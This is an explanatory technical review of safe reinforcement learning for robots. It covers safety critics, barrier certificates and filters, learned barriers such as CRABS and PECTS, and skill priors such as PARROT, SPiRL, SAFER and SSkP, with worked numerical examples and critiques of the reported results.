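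An over-cautious critic, like a learned cost that is too high, tends to stay wrong because the agent never tries the actions that the critic rejects. SQRL partly avoids this problem by training the critic on fresh experience as the policy improves. On the walking task, this later led to a much higher reward, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

Deliberately exaggerating risk makes the agent more likely to be overcautious. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that with too much exaggeration, no action would ever pass the threshold and the agent would stop altogether. Their agent therefore samples at most 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the least risky one. In their experiments, lowering the permitted failure rate also slowed learning.

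Caution helps learning when failures end the episode. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the ordinary learner's performance drop sharply whenever it tried a new policy that made the robot fall. SQRL learned faster and more steadily on the walking task because more of its episodes ran to the end.

### States the critic has never seen

A neural network scores any input, including states unlike its training data, and nothing ensures that it gives dangerous unfamiliar states high scores. Conservatism solves only part of this problem. CSC raises the scores of unfamiliar actions, but only in states already in its stored data, so this doesn't protect a robot that enters a new room.

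Another remedy is to train an ensemble of critics on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. Suppose five critics score an action's risk as 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.15. The average, 0.052, is below a safety limit of 0.1, but the highest score is above it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest score and describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely. In its tests on unfamiliar conditions, the task with the largest prediction errors was also one in which the agent behaved more cautiously.

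Running many critics takes time, which matters on a robot that must react quickly. *SEVI* (2026) trains a single network to estimate both the risk and its own uncertainty. On three robot tasks, including inserting a USB plug, it predicted unsafe trajectories better than SQRL's critic, with the largest gains in unfamiliar conditions. It also classified safe trajectories correctly at a high rate, so its accuracy did not come from labeling everything unsafe. Ensembles were competitive but slower.

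*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies an ensemble to a learned model of the environment. The method treats both predicted failures and disagreement among the ensemble's members about what will happen next as reasons to avoid an action.

Other recent designs change what the critic estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. A failure that is certain to happen within those steps therefore isn't discounted for being further away, although training gives more weight to closer failures. The critic learns in simulation, with varied physics and disturbances, and stores safe and unsafe examples separately so that rare failures aren't lost among the safe data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are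 not allowed* (2025) scores an action by the worst moment that follows instead of a discounted sum. With a graded safety signal, such as closeness to an obstacle, this keeps ten mildly risky steps from looking as bad as one collision. Such scores are closely related to barrier certificates.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a pre-trained critic to score options, which are sequences of actions, so that the agent can reject a whole sequence before starting it. The paper counts violations across entire training runs of 500,000 steps. For training on real hardware, this count is more informative than the failure rate of the final policy.

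None of these methods can supply a failure that is missing from the data. At the closed hatch, the critics in a good ensemble would disagree with each other in both worlds, so the robot would leave the hatch shut. The critics in a poor ensemble might all rate the hatch as safe, because they all learned from the same recordings, none of which showed a fall.

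## How do barrier certificates keep an agent safe, and what must be known beforehand?

A safety critic can underestimate the risk in any state, and its score gives no sign of the error. Barrier certificates replace the score with a condition that an engineer can check one step at a time. The certificate is a function h of the state, and the states where h is at least 0 form the certified set. Suppose h is below 0 in every unsafe state, and every state in the certified set has an available action that keeps h at or above 0 at the next step. Then an agent that starts in the certified set and always takes such an action never reaches an unsafe state.

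Engineers usually also limit how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α is positive, so h can fall quickly far from danger, where it is large, but cannot fall at all at h = 0. If h starts at 2 and α is 1 per second, h is at least 0.74 after one second and 0.10 after three, and it never reaches 0.

### A car approaching a wall

A car is d metres from a wall, travelling at speed v, and can brake at up to 4 m/s². An emergency stop takes v²/(2 × 4) metres, so a suitable barrier is the gap that would remain after one:

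h = d − v²/(2 × 4)

At 8 m/s the car needs 8 metres to stop, so h is 2 when the wall is 10 metres away. If the car brakes at b, h changes at −v(1 − b/4). Coasting therefore reduces h by 8 per second, while full braking keeps it constant. With α = 1, h may fall by at most 2 per second, which requires 8(1 − b/4) ≤ 2, or braking of at least 3 m/s². The table gives the minimum braking at other distances for the same speed.

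| Distance to wall | h | What the rate condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 | acceleration of at most 2 m/s² |
| 16 m | 8 | coasting or braking |
| 12 m | 4 | braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2 | braking of at least 3 m/s² |
| 8 m | 0 | full braking, 4 m/s² |
| 7 m | −1 | more braking than the car has |

At 7 metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, so a failure indicator would still be 0. But even with full braking, the car will hit the wall at 2.8 m/s. The distance d alone would therefore not work as a barrier, because it stays positive until impact.

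A larger α allows the car to brake later. With α = 4, it could still coast at 10 metres but would then have less room for error.

The engineer who wrote this h had to know where the wall is, how the car moves and how well its brakes work. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the true value of h at 10 metres is −0.67. The filter would still calculate 2 and allow the car to be there, and the car would hit the wall at 2 m/s even if it braked immediately. An agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid every violation, and in a barrier method much of that knowledge is a model of how the system moves.

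### Changing the learner's action as little as possible

The most direct use of a barrier is a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot executes it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback outright, while others execute the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed.

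For a robot that follows velocity commands immediately, this closest action has a simple formula, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use during training:

safe velocity = proposed velocity + shortfall × g / |g|²

Here g is the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The shortfall is the amount by which the proposal misses the rate condition, or 0 if the proposal meets it.

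Suppose a wall is half a metre to the robot's right, so that h = 0.5 and g = (−1, 0), and α is 1. The policy outputs a velocity of (1.0, 0.8), which is 1.0 m/s to the right and 0.8 m/s forward. The robot may approach the wall at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the shortfall is 0.5 and the filter changes the velocity to (0.5, 0.8), leaving the forward speed unchanged.

The rate condition applies continuously, but a computer corrects the robot only at intervals, so h can fall further than intended between corrections. Yang and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero as the intervals get shorter. They consider intervals of 0.01 seconds or less typically short enough.

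Making the smallest safe change to the policy's action can leave the robot stuck. If a pillar stands directly between the robot and its goal and the policy keeps proposing to go straight ahead, the filter slows the robot down but never steers it around the pillar. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists this kind of deadlock among the open problems of barrier methods, along with infeasibility, where no action meets all the constraints. For example, a car has no permitted action if it must brake at 3 m/s² or more because of a wall ahead but at 2 m/s² or less because of a lorry close behind.

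### What the agent learns behind a filter

A filter can also hide the consequences of bad proposals. In the wall example, the filter turns proposals to move right at 0.6, 1.0 or 2.0 m/s into the same movement at 0.5 m/s. Cao and colleagues note that the learner then has little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

CBF-RL addresses this by also using barriers to shape the reward. It penalizes the agent for the shortfall and for the difference between the proposed and executed actions. With the setting from the navigation experiment, the proposal to move right at 1.0 m/s would incur penalties of 0.5 for the shortfall and 0.63 for the difference, before weighting.

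In that experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded on 1,000 random test courses.

| Trained with | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only a filter came to depend on it, and once the filter was off, it did worse than an agent trained with no protection. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter at runtime, but the filter prevented collisions during training and also seems to have made the policy more robust. When the robot's movements were randomly disturbed, the success rate fell by 1 percentage point for the agent trained with both and run without the filter, and by 4.3 points for the agent trained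 with only the penalty.

Yang and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation to control 12 lower-body joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid, and ran it on the physical robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier stumbled.

The barriers in these results were much simpler than the robot. One measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the other measured the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair. Both could stay positive while the robot fell over. The paper gives no failure rate for the humanoid, and its claim to avoid violations during training covers only the navigation task.

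Cao and colleagues instead change how the filter intervenes. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with that of a fallback policy:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises towards 1 as the safety margin shrinks. Until it reaches 1, the learner's proposal still affects the executed action, so the learner can find out which proposals are better. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. At λ = 0.8, the executed action has a fifth of the usual random spread.

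The designer must supply a fallback policy that gives a safe action in every state, which is demanding. The formula for λ also assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. If the learner would pass a pillar on the left and the fallback policy would pass it on the right, a blend of the two actions could steer the agent into it. Cao and colleagues report strong safety in simulation and also trained their method on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

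### Learning the barrier, the model and the policy together

In CBF-RL, people wrote h by hand. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) introduced CRABS, an algorithm that learns h along with the policy and a model of the environment. The designer supplies a definition of the unsafe states and a safe starting policy, which may earn almost no reward. The definition need not include states from which an accident is already unavoidable, such as the car at 7 metres, because CRABS has to find these itself.

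The learned h must meet three requirements:

- h is at least 0 in the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where h is at least 0, the policy's action leads to another such state, whichever of the model's predictions turns out to be correct.

CRABS builds the first two into the formula for h:

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

Here f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At the start, f(s) − f(s₀) is 0, so h is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31. In an unsafe state, B alone makes h negative. These two requirements hold whatever the network has learned, so training can focus on the third.

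Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent collects data with a noisy version of its current policy. At each step it samples 100 actions and takes one that the model predicts will keep h at or above 0. If there is none, it takes the certified policy's own action.
2. CRABS retrains its model of the environment on all the data so far.
3. It searches for certified states from which the policy would lead outside the certified set, and adjusts h to remove them. The search keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards the worst cases.
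4. It trains the policy to earn more reward, and uses the same kind of search to find and correct actions that would leave the certified set.

The last step uses the barrier in the third way, to constrain the policy update. Constrained policy optimisation limits an update by its predicted average cost, whereas CRABS tries to ensure that the new policy keeps h at or above 0 from every certified state.

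The certified set grows for two reasons. Training penalises any drop in h below its previous value, which makes the set less likely to shrink. New data also make the model more accurate, so it predicts fewer possible outcomes for each action and CRABS can certify more states.

### What zero violations means for CRABS

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with two to four state dimensions. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other three rewarded the agent for approaching the safety limit, for example by swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it fall past about 86 degrees. CRABS had no safety violations in four runs on each task. Earlier methods generally had hundreds of violations before earning a decent reward, and at least 80 on the simple pendulum.

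The comparison included CPO and two methods that use safety critics, SQRL and Recovery RL. The safety-critic methods received 40,000 recorded steps in advance, including some from unsafe trajectories that didn't count towards their totals. An ordinary algorithm whose only safety mechanism was a penalty earned the most reward on the two cart-pole tasks.

The violation count reported for CRABS excludes any violations that occurred while Luo and Ma were obtaining its safe starting policy. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm for 100,000 steps and kept the first intermediate policy that was safe. On the two cart-pole tasks, they also trained the first model on 500 safe trajectories from noisy versions of the starting policy.

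Four clean runs on a task are limited evidence. If half of all runs contained a violation, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing four without one.

The safety argument depends on a calibrated model, meaning one whose set of predicted next states always includes the true one. CRABS approximates this with five neural networks and treats their five average predictions as the full set of possible next states. If all five networks make the same mistake, the true next state may lie outside that set, and h can drop below 0 without warning. The search for weak points can also miss some. Luo and Ma say they offer no formal guarantee for the whole method.

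When they replaced the learned barrier h with one they wrote by hand, the agent earned little reward in these tasks and had many violations. They suspect that it sometimes had no action that would keep it inside the certified set.

The main obstacle to handling larger systems is that the model needs far more data as the number of state dimensions grows. Computing time is also an obstacle. CRABS took about 12 hours per run on three of the tasks and 60 hours on the fourth, where learning the barrier used more than half of that time. Kushwaha and Biron likewise conclude that high-dimensional and partly observed systems remain the main limit for barrier methods.

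### A safety value function as a barrier

One way to find a barrier is to calculate how well the agent could protect itself from each state. Let m(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for unsafe states. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. If the outcome of each action is certain, V satisfies:

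V(s) = the smaller of m(s) and the best V(s′) that any action can reach

V(s) can never exceed the best value at the next step, so the safest action never lowers V, which is all a barrier needs. The car's h is an example. When the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, the safest policy is full braking, which stops it 2 metres short, so V and h are both 2. V is also the least restrictive barrier, because it is at least 0 in every state from which the agent can stay safe.

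A discounted safety critic doesn't automatically have this property. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that leads to certain failure in 240 steps has a score of about 0.09, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the state is accepted as safe. The score then rises by about 1% per step, and after 12 steps it is above the threshold whatever the agent does. So the agent can't always stay within the set of states below the threshold.

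A learned V is only approximately a barrier, and the condition can fail in some states even when the average error is small. An engineer with a good model can test the condition one step at a time, without waiting for an accident, but testing every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

Eisele and colleagues trained a related value function for their filter under model uncertainty. The filter earns 1 for each step in which the state is safe and the model reliable, and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) when either condition fails. The resulting value Q gives a lower bound on the average time until failure:

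average time to failure ≥ ln((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2) / ln γ

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means an average of at least 69 steps before failure, and a value of 90 means at least 298. This bound is weaker than a barrier because some runs can still fail early when the average is 298 steps. It also holds only if the value is accurate.

On the cart-pole task, Eisele and colleagues' method failed at most once in each of ten runs. They also applied it to a simulated walker with 17 state dimensions and six action dimensions, many more than in the systems on which CRABS was tested. The region where the model was reliable expanded less on the walker than on the cart-pole, and the walker's reward stopped improving. They consider this slow expansion in high-dimensional systems a limitation of their method.

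### When nobody can write down the unsafe states

CRABS can construct the barrier certificate h to be negative in every unsafe state because the designer supplies a formula for those states. Without a formula, the algorithm has to learn where h should be negative.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a laser scanner to collect examples of unsafe states without the robot having to enter them. At each step, software uses the scanner's readings to find nearby positions where the robot would touch an obstacle, and labels those states unsafe. The method then trains a network to learn an h that is positive in the safe examples, is negative in the unsafe ones, and meets the rate condition in the states the robot has visited.

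The PECTS method uses a barrier certificate for predictive control. Before each action, the robot simulates many action sequences, 25 or 40 steps long, with a learned model. It discards sequences that break the barrier condition at any step and executes the first action of the best remaining one. If five attempts produce no acceptable sequence, the robot ignores the reward and chooses the sequence with the best safety margin.

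PECTS trained three simulated vehicles on two tasks each. The states had three or four dimensions, plus goal information in tasks that had a goal. After 500 training episodes, its policies were safe in all 1,000 test episodes for each combination of vehicle and task. A similar planner that used a classifier for unsafe states instead of a barrier was also fully safe in five of the six combinations, but it was safe in only 89.5% of episodes when a car had to follow a circle. Unlike a classifier that recognises collisions, a barrier must also account for whether the car can still avoid one.

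These results are for finished policies. Kaypak and colleagues don't report how many collisions happened during training, and early in training the robot often found no acceptable sequence. The labels also contained some expert knowledge, so the designers had in effect written part of the barrier by hand. For a vehicle controlled through its acceleration, the software enlarged the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its approach speed, which is the same term as the stopping distance in the car's h.

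Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further, because a large enough gust can push any robot out of the certified set. PECTS requires h to stay above a fixed share κ of its current value only on average. From this condition, Kaypak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of leaving the set within K steps. The bound counts only κᴷ of the robot's current h. With their κ of 0.95, that share is 28% of the current h after 25 steps (half a second) and 8% after 50.

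In one test episode, an earlier bound stayed close to 1, so it ruled out almost nothing. The new bound was close to 0 for 25 steps, but for 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall. The calculation also used the true distribution of the disturbances, which the designer of a real robot would have to estimate.

Even this bound applies to real accidents only if the learned certified set contains no unsafe state and the model's errors are small enough for the barrier condition to hold in the real environment. Labels can't establish the first condition, because h may be negative in thousands of unsafe states held back for testing and still be wrong in a few others. Since training steers the policy toward reward, it will tend to lead the policy through a wrongly certified state that lies on a shortcut.

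A barrier built on expert demonstrations has the same weakness. In the earlier grid example, the expert's route gave good evidence that X was forbidden but didn't show whether the lower squares were too. A barrier based on that route could always keep the agent out of X and still let it enter a deadly square below. The barrier can keep the agent inside the learned set, but whether that set is safe depends on the examples.

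A barrier also doesn't show the agent where to find rewards. This was mostly not a problem in these experiments because the tasks gave frequent rewards. In the CRABS tasks, the agent earned reward at every step based on the cart's position or the pole's angle, and the navigation tasks for CBF-RL and PECTS rewarded each bit of progress towards the goal.

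## How do skills learned from earlier data help with sparse rewards, and do they keep exploration safe?

An agent that picks every small movement at random will almost never complete a long task. If lifting a cup takes 40 suitable actions in a row, and a random action is suitable half the time, the agent succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If it instead chooses among ready-made movements of ten actions each, such as reaching for an object or closing the gripper, it needs only four suitable choices. Even if only one in five of these movements is suitable at each point, the agent succeeds in 1 attempt in 625.

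A skill is a ready-made movement that an agent can learn from recordings of earlier tasks. Skills could make learning safer by shortening it, because an agent that finds the reward sooner has fewer chances to violate a safety constraint. But skills can also raise the violation rate, because a robot arm that twitches at random near its starting position seldom touches anything, while one that reaches for objects may hit whatever is in the way.

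### Turning random numbers into useful actions

Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, trained a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, on actions from successful trials of many tasks. Their method, PARROT, learns a function f that turns random numbers z and a camera image into an action:

action = f(z, image)

Training adjusts f until z drawn from a standard normal distribution produces actions like those recorded in similar scenes. Suppose the recorded gripper speeds in one scene average 3 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm/s. Then f(z) = 3 + 0.5z would fit them, so z = 0 gives a speed of 3 cm/s and z = 1 gives 3.5 cm/s.

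On a new task, f stays fixed and the agent learns a policy that chooses z instead of choosing the action directly. At first the policy draws z at random from the normal distribution, so even an untrained agent makes movements that were useful in earlier tasks. With several objects in front of it, the arm tends to reach for one of them. Because f is invertible, every action corresponds to some z, so the agent can in principle learn behaviour missing from the recordings, but in practice it may never try such behaviour. In the example, a speed of 0 requires z = −6, and only about one random draw in a billion is that low.

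Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on a robot arm that received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A script with random variations had collected 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps, all ending with an object grasped or moved. The trajectories needed no reward labels or task names, and the new tasks used objects that did not appear in them. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm, made no progress on any task when trained without the trajectories. PARROT learned faster than the other methods on most tasks, although it still needed thousands of trials to reach a high success rate. About 10,000 trajectories were enough for good performance, and 5,000 were still much better than none.

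The recordings also have to include the kinds of movement the new task needs. A model trained on picking up and placing objects helped the agent learn to grasp, but with a model trained only on grasping, the agent almost never succeeded at placing, probably because the recordings never showed the gripper opening. Singh and colleagues did not measure safety and suggested safe exploration as future work.

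### Skills that last several steps

PARROT chooses a new z at every step. SPiRL (skill-prior reinforcement learning), the method that Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced, instead learns skills that are short sequences of actions. It trains three networks on the recordings:

- An encoder compresses each sequence of actions into a point in a ten-dimensional space.
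- A decoder turns any point in that space back into a sequence of actions.
- A skill prior predicts, from the current state, which skills the recordings are likely to contain there. If the robot is holding a kettle, lifting it is more likely than sweeping the floor.

The high-level policy picks a point, the agent executes the whole decoded sequence, and the policy then picks again. It learns by maximising

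reward − α × D(policy, prior)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices depart from the prior's. If the policy always picks a skill to which the prior gives a probability of p, D equals ln(1/p). This is 0.7 for a skill with a prior probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent therefore uses unusual skills only if they earn enough extra reward. Before it has found any reward, the second term alone keeps the policy close to the prior, so the agent goes on trying plausible skills. A penalty for violations, by contrast, teaches an agent in that position to stand still.

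In one test, an agent had to cross a maze and received a reward only near the goal. SPiRL learned skills from 85,000 trajectories recorded in smaller mazes with other layouts, and it reached the goal. The four methods it was compared with never did during training. In a simulated kitchen, 400 recordings of a human-controlled robot arm were enough for SPiRL to learn new combinations of actions such as opening a microwave and switching on a stove.

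The skill prior was essential. Without it, the agent chose skills at random, and many led to collisions in the maze. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that priors learned from human demonstrations could keep exploration safe in applications such as autonomous driving, but their experiments did not test this. Longer skills also add a risk, because the policy doesn't choose again until the skill ends. A car halfway through a skill could not respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

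Later methods use the agent's recordings differently. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes two of them. ASPiRe learns a separate prior from each dataset and weights the priors according to the task, and SkiMo plans with a learned model of what each skill does.

### Why good examples are not enough

Slack and colleagues pointed out that training a generative model only on safe, successful recordings gives it no specific reason to rate unsafe actions as unlikely. The training makes the recorded actions more likely, but the model never sees an unsafe one. Generative models are known to handle unfamiliar data badly, and sometimes rate it as more likely than their training data. For instance, a model that has seen only clean lifts from wide containers might recommend the same movement above a narrow one, where the arm would hit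 the rim.

When Slack and colleagues tested PARROT on state-action pairs that it had not seen in training, it assigned high likelihood to many unsafe ones. Adding unsafe steps from successful trajectories to its training data led to more violations and fewer successes. PARROT can only learn to imitate its training data, and learning from unsafe examples requires a model that can use them without copying them.

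### How SAFER uses unsafe examples

SAFER extends PARROT in three ways. The first is a latent safety variable c, a short list of numbers that summarises what matters for safety in the current situation. Nobody has to define what the numbers mean. A network infers c from the last 16 camera images, which may show an obstacle that is hidden in the current image.

The second addition is a contrastive objective, which trains the model on safe and unsafe actions together:

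log p(safe action) − λ × log p(unsafe action) − D(c)

Here p is the likelihood the model assigns to an action given the current state and c. The first term rewards the model for making safe actions likely, and the second rewards it for making unsafe actions unlikely. The last term keeps the distribution of c close to a simple standard one. Training quickly diverged when Slack and colleagues treated c as an ordinary vector and left this term out.

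Slack and colleagues tried very small values of λ, 0.0001 and 0.00001. At the larger value, making an unsafe action 1,000 times less likely improves the objective only as much as making a safe action 0.07% more likely. A large λ would be risky because the second term can grow without limit as the likelihood of an unsafe action approaches zero. They froze this term whenever it began to diverge.

SAFER also limits z to the range from −η to η. In the gripper example, η = 2 would allow only speeds between 2 and 4 cm/s. PARROT's invertibility means the agent can still take any unsafe action. SAFER's limit excludes the least likely actions, but leaves the agent less freedom. The designer chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe actions, and an algorithm finds η from the labelled recordings. Suppose a limit of 3 admits 900 safe and 300 unsafe recorded actions, so that 25% are unsafe, while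 a limit of 2 admits 850 safe and 150 unsafe ones, so that 15% are unsafe. If the designer accepts 15%, η would be 2.

### What happened in the grasping tasks

Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks modelled on the board game *Operation*, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. They used six of the harder tasks for evaluation. A noisy script collected the training data, and the paper's wording suggests 1,000,000 steps per task rather than in total. Each step had one label for whether it was unsafe and another for whether it belonged to a successful attempt. The simulator can supply these labels automatically, but a person giving one safety label per second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to label a million steps.

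The agent then learned each evaluation task for 50,000 steps. Its reward was −1 per step until it removed the object, and it received no signal about violations. The table shows the average success rate, followed by the average number of violations during those steps. Prior Explore takes 90% of its actions from SAFER's model and the rest from an ordinary learner.

| Task | SAC from scratch | PARROT | Prior Explore | SAFER |
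|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% / 2,045 | 0.0% / 6,332 | 1.8% / 6,203 | 21.0% / 610 |
| 2 | 0.0% / 876 | 12.8% / 307 | 1.5% / 2,240 | 87.4% / 51 |
| 3 | 0.0% / 1,055 | 25.7% / 13 | 3.0% / 2,867 | 89.3% / 10 |
| 4 | 0.0% / 2,736 | 16.1% / 541 | 1.8% / 4,525 | 28.1% / 455 |
| 5 | 0.0% / 2,188 | 33.9% / 2,414 | 1.1% / 4,669 | 54.4% / 1,707 |
| 6 | 2.3% / 756 | 6.3% / 932 | 1.0% / 2,596 | 83.3% / 7 |

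PARROT, which learned only from good behaviour, had far fewer violations than learning from scratch on three of the six tasks. On task 1, it had three times as many and never succeeded. It also had more on tasks 5 and 6, but those differences are smaller than the variation between runs. PARROT's violations were concentrated early in training, when the agent relied most on the actions to which the model gave high probability.

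SAFER had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of violations on every task. It had only negligibly fewer violations than PARROT on task 3, and on task 4 the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On task 5, SAFER still had a violation about once every 29 steps, only 22% fewer than learning from scratch. Since the agent receives no violation signal on the new task, it has no direct way to detect and correct its model's errors about actions.

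Both the safety variable and the contrastive objective seem to be necessary. PARROT with a latent variable but no unsafe examples had about 18,500 violations across the six tasks, compared with 10,500 for ordinary PARROT and 2,800 for SAFER. When Slack and colleagues kept the contrastive objective but removed the safety variable, the success rate never rose above 10% on tasks 2 and 5. They report a success rate of at least 60% for SAFER on both tasks, but their results table gives 54.4% for task 5.

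Slack and colleagues assume that no cost function is available while SAFER learns the new task, so they did not compare it with any method that uses one at that stage. Their results therefore do not show how SAFER would compare with a constrained optimiser or an online safety critic when a sensor can detect violations. SAFER also needs recordings of unsafe behaviour, and collecting them on a physical robot would involve real violations.

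### Does SAFER's guarantee hold?

Slack and colleagues claim that there is always some limit η within which every action is safe, so any policy restricted to that range would be safe, whatever it had learned. They assume that every state has a safe action and that the trained model assigns every safe action a much higher likelihood than any unsafe one. The second assumption already includes most of what the model has to learn. It would have to hold even in states missing from the recordings, where generative models are least reliable.

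The proof also has a gap. It treats the most likely actions as those with z closest to 0, but an action's likelihood depends on how much f stretches or compresses the values around it as well. In one dimension:

likelihood of an action = normal density at z / slope of f at z

The normal density is 0.40 at z = 0 and 0.054 at z = 2. If f has a slope of 20 at z = 0 and 0.5 at z = 2, the action at z = 0 has a likelihood of 0.02 and the action at z = 2 has a likelihood of about 0.11. If the first action is unsafe and the second is safe, the model correctly assigns a higher likelihood to the safe one. But limiting z to a range from −η to η can't exclude the unsafe action, because that range always contains z = 0.

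The experiments used a looser limit than the theorem, allowing up to 15% of actions to be unsafe. When Slack and colleagues drew actions at random from the model, the share of unsafe ones matched this limit well. But a trained policy does not choose at random, and if the quickest way to remove an object relies on unsafe actions, the policy may learn to use them most of the time.

The 15% limit allows 7,500 violations in 50,000 steps. Every average in the table is below that, even those for learning from scratch, so staying within the limit is weak evidence of safety. Prior Explore took most of its actions from SAFER's model but had more violations than learning from scratch on all six tasks, so the model alone was not enough to make exploration safe.

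On task 5, Slack and colleagues found the best balance between safety and performance with a limit near 15%. A much tighter limit reduced violations but kept the agent from exploring enough to solve the task.

### Estimating the risk of a whole skill

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) introduces safe skill planning (SSkP), which lets the agent keep learning about safety during the new task. SSkP uses the same kind of skill model as SPiRL, with skills of ten actions, and adds a risk predictor. This network estimates the probability that a skill will cause a violation if the agent starts it in the current state.

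The recordings contain few violations, and an action that caused no accident may still have been unsafe, for example if a robot was off balance and recovered by luck. SSkP therefore uses positive-unlabelled learning, which needs confirmed examples of only one class. It labels a state and skill as positive, meaning dangerous, if a violation followed within ten steps. It treats all the others as unlabelled and assumes that a share λ of them are dangerous.

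Suppose that 10% of the unlabelled examples are really dangerous, and that the predictor gives dangerous examples a risk of 0.8 and safe ones 0.1. The usual training loss for an example labelled safe is −ln(1 − risk), which is 1.61 for the dangerous examples and 0.105 for the safe ones. If the algorithm treated every unlabelled example as safe, the average loss would be 0.256, and most of it would come from dangerous examples that the predictor had rated correctly. Training would then push those risk estimates down. SSkP subtracts the share that the hidden dangerous examples should contribute, which it estimates from the confirmed ones:

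0.256 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.095

This is exactly what the safe examples contribute. The correction works if the designer estimates λ well and the hidden dangerous examples resemble the confirmed ones. The hidden examples may differ, because every confirmed example comes from the last ten steps before a violation.

Before each decision, SSkP uses the predictor to search for a safer skill:

1. Draw 512 skills from a normal distribution based on the current policy's choices.
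2. Predict the risk of each skill and keep the 64 with the lowest risk.
3. Fit a new normal distribution to those 64 skills.
4. Repeat until the distribution has been refined six times, then draw one skill from it and execute it.

The search ranks skills by predicted risk alone, so reward affects the choice only through the policy's initial distribution. If predicted risk fell steadily in one direction, six rounds would move the average choice about 2.9 standard deviations from where the policy started. The policy would choose a skill that far out only about 0.2% of the time. Predicted risk can therefore determine the choice almost entirely, which is useful if the predictions are right but may reduce reward if they are wrong. After each episode, SSkP adds the new experience to its examples and retrains the predictor.

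### How SSkP compares with other methods

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots: Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. A violation occurred when the robot fell over or its head hit the ground, and it ended the episode. They compared SSkP with three other methods:

- Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy when a safety critic predicts danger.
- CPQ, which first learns from recordings and penalises actions that it estimates to be unsafe.
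- SMBPO, which learns a model of the environment and penalises trajectories that the model predicts will become unsafe.

Their score divides the average reward per step by the total number of violations during online training, then multiplies by 1,000. Higher scores are better. The table gives the average and spread over five runs.

| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
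| Ant | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 28.7 ± 16.7 |
| Cheetah | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 |
| Hopper | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 5.7 ± 1.2 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

SSkP came first on three robots and second to SMBPO on Ant. If the spreads are standard deviations, its lead over the next best method is less than 1.5 standard errors on each of the three, so chance could explain any of these leads. The number of runs is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Guo (2025), reports the same 16 averages from only three runs. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed at least some of them.

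The score also doesn't show how many violations occurred, since halving both the reward and the violations leaves it unchanged. CPQ had the fewest violations of the four methods but scored badly because it learned little. At a Humanoid score of 0.72, an average reward of 1 per step would come with about 1,400 violations. Anyone planning to train a physical robot would care more about the number of violations than about the ratio.

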